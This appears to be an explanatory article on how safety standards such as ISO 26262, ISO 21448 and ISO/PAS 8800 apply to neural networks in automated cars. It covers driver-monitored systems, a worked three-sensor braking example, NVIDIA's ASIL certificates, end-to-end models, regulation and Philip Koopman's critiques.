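### What the driver contributes

SAE International sorts automated driving into numbered levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its stated operating conditions.

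Most cars with neural networks are at Level 2 or below, where the driver does much of the safety work. Werling and colleagues explain the method with a lane-keeping system:

1. If the system turned the wheel violently, no driver could correct it in time, so this hazard is ASIL D.
2. Conventional software limits how hard and how fast the system may steer. It needs no camera, and the engineers develop it to ASIL D.
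3. Within those limits, the network can still steer gently out of the lane, but an attentive driver can easily correct that. The hazard rates C1 for controllability and usually ends up as QM, the class with no ASIL.
4. Under ISO 21448, the developers then set an acceptable rate for the gentle errors, such as one in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours of driving without one would support that rate.

The ASIL D claim is therefore true of the limiter. Automatic emergency braking works similarly. Unwanted hard braking needs strict limits, but if the network misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake, as in a car without the feature.

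This reasoning depends on the driver paying attention. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed what happens if the hands-off feature switches on by mistake when the car is beside a motorway instead of on it. They rated the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. If the driver had stopped watching, controllability would be C3 and the rating would rise to ASIL A. They warn that developers often take a QM rating to mean that a part needs no safety analysis. Under ISO 21448, this hazard still needs a full assessment because it could injure someone and the driver might not prevent it.

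The safeguard can also be a conventional monitor rather than a driver. Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which could release gas into the cabin or catch fire. A monitor can measure voltage and temperature and block a dangerous estimate. Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to intervene in every way the network can fail, or some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. Covering every failure is feasible for a battery but much harder for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

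### A car in the middle of two lanes

When the driver may look away, the network's mistakes matter much more. Werling and colleagues work through a case with simplified figures. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car has to detect the stopped vehicle and brake.

1. Fleet data suggests that this happens once in 50 hours of driving, or 0.02 times an hour.
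2. If the car did not react, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would kill someone. That is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal crashes an hour.
3. The developers allow this scenario a budget of 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes an hour. The car may therefore fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases, or one in two million.
4. The ratings are S3, C3 and E2, which give ASIL B.

The hazard escapes ASIL D only because the situation is fairly rare.

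By the rule of three, showing a miss rate of one in two million would take six million encounters without a miss. The proposed design instead uses three channels, based on a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on separate data. A simple voting program brakes if at least two channels ask for it. If each channel misses the obstacle with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is about 3p²:

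3p² = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

Each channel is then allowed to miss about one obstacle in 2,400, and about 7,300 encounters without a miss would support that rate. The vote also prevents the car from braking when only one channel detects an obstacle that does not exist.

The benefit of combining sensors depends on their failing independently. If two sensors missed the obstacle at the same time in one encounter in 100,000, the car would exceed its limit twentyfold. For the final assessment, Werling and colleagues therefore model how speed, weather and other factors affect all the channels together, then simulate large numbers of encounters, instead of relying on this simple formula.

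In their example, the simulation revealed a shared cause. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle at a shorter distance, and the car needed more room to stop. The risk from this scenario alone exceeded the acceptable risk for the entire system. The engineers solved the problem by limiting how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it, rather than by improving the networks. They chose this limit because vehicles tended to stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane was congested. It works even when none of the networks has detected the obstacle.

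The system still depends partly on the networks to meet its safety requirement. Decomposition could not lower their ASIL because each channel would have to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and none can, so all three stay at ASIL B. Their hardware and code have to meet the usual ISO 26262 requirements, while makers address the trained models' mistakes statistically. Beyond Level 2, makers have to base the safety claim at least partly on the networks, though they can avoid depending on any single one.

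### What an ASIL D certificate covers

Chip makers advertise ASIL D for computers that run neural networks. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has published enough about its certificates to show what they mean. The assessor in each case below was TÜV SÜD, a German testing company:

| Product | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Core development process | ASIL D | How the company's engineers work |
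| Orin chip | ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random ones | Design mistakes and physical faults in the chip |
| Orin circuit board, and the board and chip together | ASIL D, concept stage only | The plans, before assessment of the finished product |
| DRIVE OS 5.2 operating system | ASIL B | System software |
| DriveOS 6.0 operating system | ASIL D | System software |

NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (2023) reports the results for the process, chip and boards. Burke's *Safe Travels* reported the ASIL B certificate for the earlier operating system, and NVIDIA (2025) announced ASIL D for its successor.

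A buyer who saw only "ASIL D" might not realise that the Orin chip met ASIL B for random faults. Carmakers can make up the difference by adding a second chip or other safeguards, but they must show that these are sufficient. Suppliers also develop such parts for an imagined car, as "safety elements out of context", so the carmaker must confirm that the real car matches the supplier's assumptions, such as how quickly another controller reacts to an error signal.

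NVIDIA says the latest version of the operating system, Halos Core, also complies with ASIL D and includes certified support for the libraries that run neural networks. This is useful evidence that the computer will do a network's arithmetic correctly and that a crash in one program will not disable another. It provides no evidence about the network's weights, so a certified library can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong answer. NVIDIA explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to show separately that perception failures are rare enough.

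The company also runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether its partners' products work safely with its own. The laboratory's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), issued by the US accreditation board ANAB, covers inspections under ISO/PAS 8800 and other documents. But it classes the laboratory as a "second party" body and describes its method as document review. A favourable report would mean that a partner's documents met the requirements, which is weaker than an independent finding that the partner's car drives safely.

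### One network from camera to steering

Older automated cars divide driving into stages. One network detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. An end-to-end model replaces these stages with a single network that takes in sensor data and produces the path. NVIDIA argues that this avoids overcomplicated software and handles the variety of real traffic better.

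An end-to-end model also removes intermediate outputs to which engineers used to attach requirements. A detection network outputs a list of objects, so testers can check whether it found a pedestrian at 50 metres, and a conventional program can compare the list with the radar. An end-to-end model may never produce such a list. If the car passes a pedestrian at a safe distance, testers cannot easily tell whether the model detected the pedestrian or would have taken the same path anyway. Retraining can also have wider effects, because an update meant to improve lane changes may also alter how the car reacts to cyclists.

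A separate system can still check the path. In the design NVIDIA published in 2025, an end-to-end model runs beside a conventional modular system, and safety guardrails select either the model's plan or a fallback. The guardrails can easily enforce a speed limit or a maximum steering angle. But to reject a path that would hit a pedestrian, they have to detect the pedestrian, usually with another neural network, so the safety argument then depends on how reliably they do that.

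Some newer models also reason in words before they act. NVIDIA offers one such family, Alpamayo, for uses where it considers explanations essential. A written explanation may help engineers investigate a mistake, but as safety evidence it has the same weakness as other explanations of a network's output.

Large language models also create a timing problem, because a model that writes out its reasoning may take longer in a complicated situation, which is often when the car has the least time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the risk that such a model delays the steering and the problem of aligning its behaviour with human values. It finds that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 offer incomplete solutions to both, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections.

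### What the law asks for

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. Those standards cover particular equipment, such as brakes and lights, and none requires ISO 26262 or sets an ASIL for a neural network. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, usually after the cars are on the road.

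European countries, Japan and many others apply UN regulations, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping, including Level 3 systems such as BMW's. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept to the authority, show how the system handles faults and difficult traffic, and pass tests. The regulation calls for assessors who are competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but it does not specify which ASIL the manufacturer's networks need.

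The standards can also matter indirectly. Nolte and colleagues note that product laws typically hold developers to the state of the art, which may include industry standards. After a crash, a company that ignored ISO 21448 might have to explain why. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because it leaves most requirements for type-approved vehicles to future vehicle rules.

Regulators are moving towards safety cases. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote that June. The draft requires a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. In the United States, a draft House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. Under both proposals, the developer would have to argue that the whole automated system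 is safe, and could decide how ASILs fit into that argument.

### The critics and the industry

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent years criticising how companies argue that automated cars are safe. Nolte and colleagues quote his remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process that leads from requirements down to code and back up through testing. In his view, careful engineering gives people good reason to expect a system to be safe, and testing then confirms or refutes that expectation. Training on data weakens that reason, so the safety argument has to rely on tests more than they can justify.

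Nolte and colleagues, several of whom work for vehicle and chip makers, reply that machine learning is only part of the cause. Any car on public roads will meet situations its developers did not foresee, even if its software is written by hand. This argument is fair for requirements but less persuasive for the rest of the V-model, because reviewers can at least read hand-written software.

Koopman also objects to judging safety by an average. A fleet could reduce total deaths while putting pedestrians or road workers at greater risk, and he does not consider that acceptable. BMW's criterion is open to this objection because it compares the rates of slight, severe and fatal injuries with those of human drivers, but not separately for each group of road users. A system that protected its passengers very well could therefore pass while being more dangerous than human drivers to people outside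 the car. This weakness matters less in a motorway traffic jam, where there are few pedestrians, than it would for a robotaxi in a city.

He led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and interaction with vulnerable road users. An independent assessor checks the case. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance, but it requires developers to choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case. For example, if the case assumes that a network misses no more than one cyclist in 10,000, the company must keep measuring that rate in service, and a higher rate would invalidate part of the argument even if nobody had been hurt.

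BMW's framework includes some of the same safeguards. A team reviews every case in which a car stops itself because the driver did not take over or the system could not continue safely, and BMW can switch the feature off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues say the system is performing as expected, but publish no field results with that statement. They also argue that ISO 26262's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability are too coarse for some hazards, and that a future edition should link each ASIL to a failure probability and explain how to split requirements between channels that are all imperfect. Assessors would then have a number to check, but at ASIL D the developers would still need enough data to show that their networks met it.
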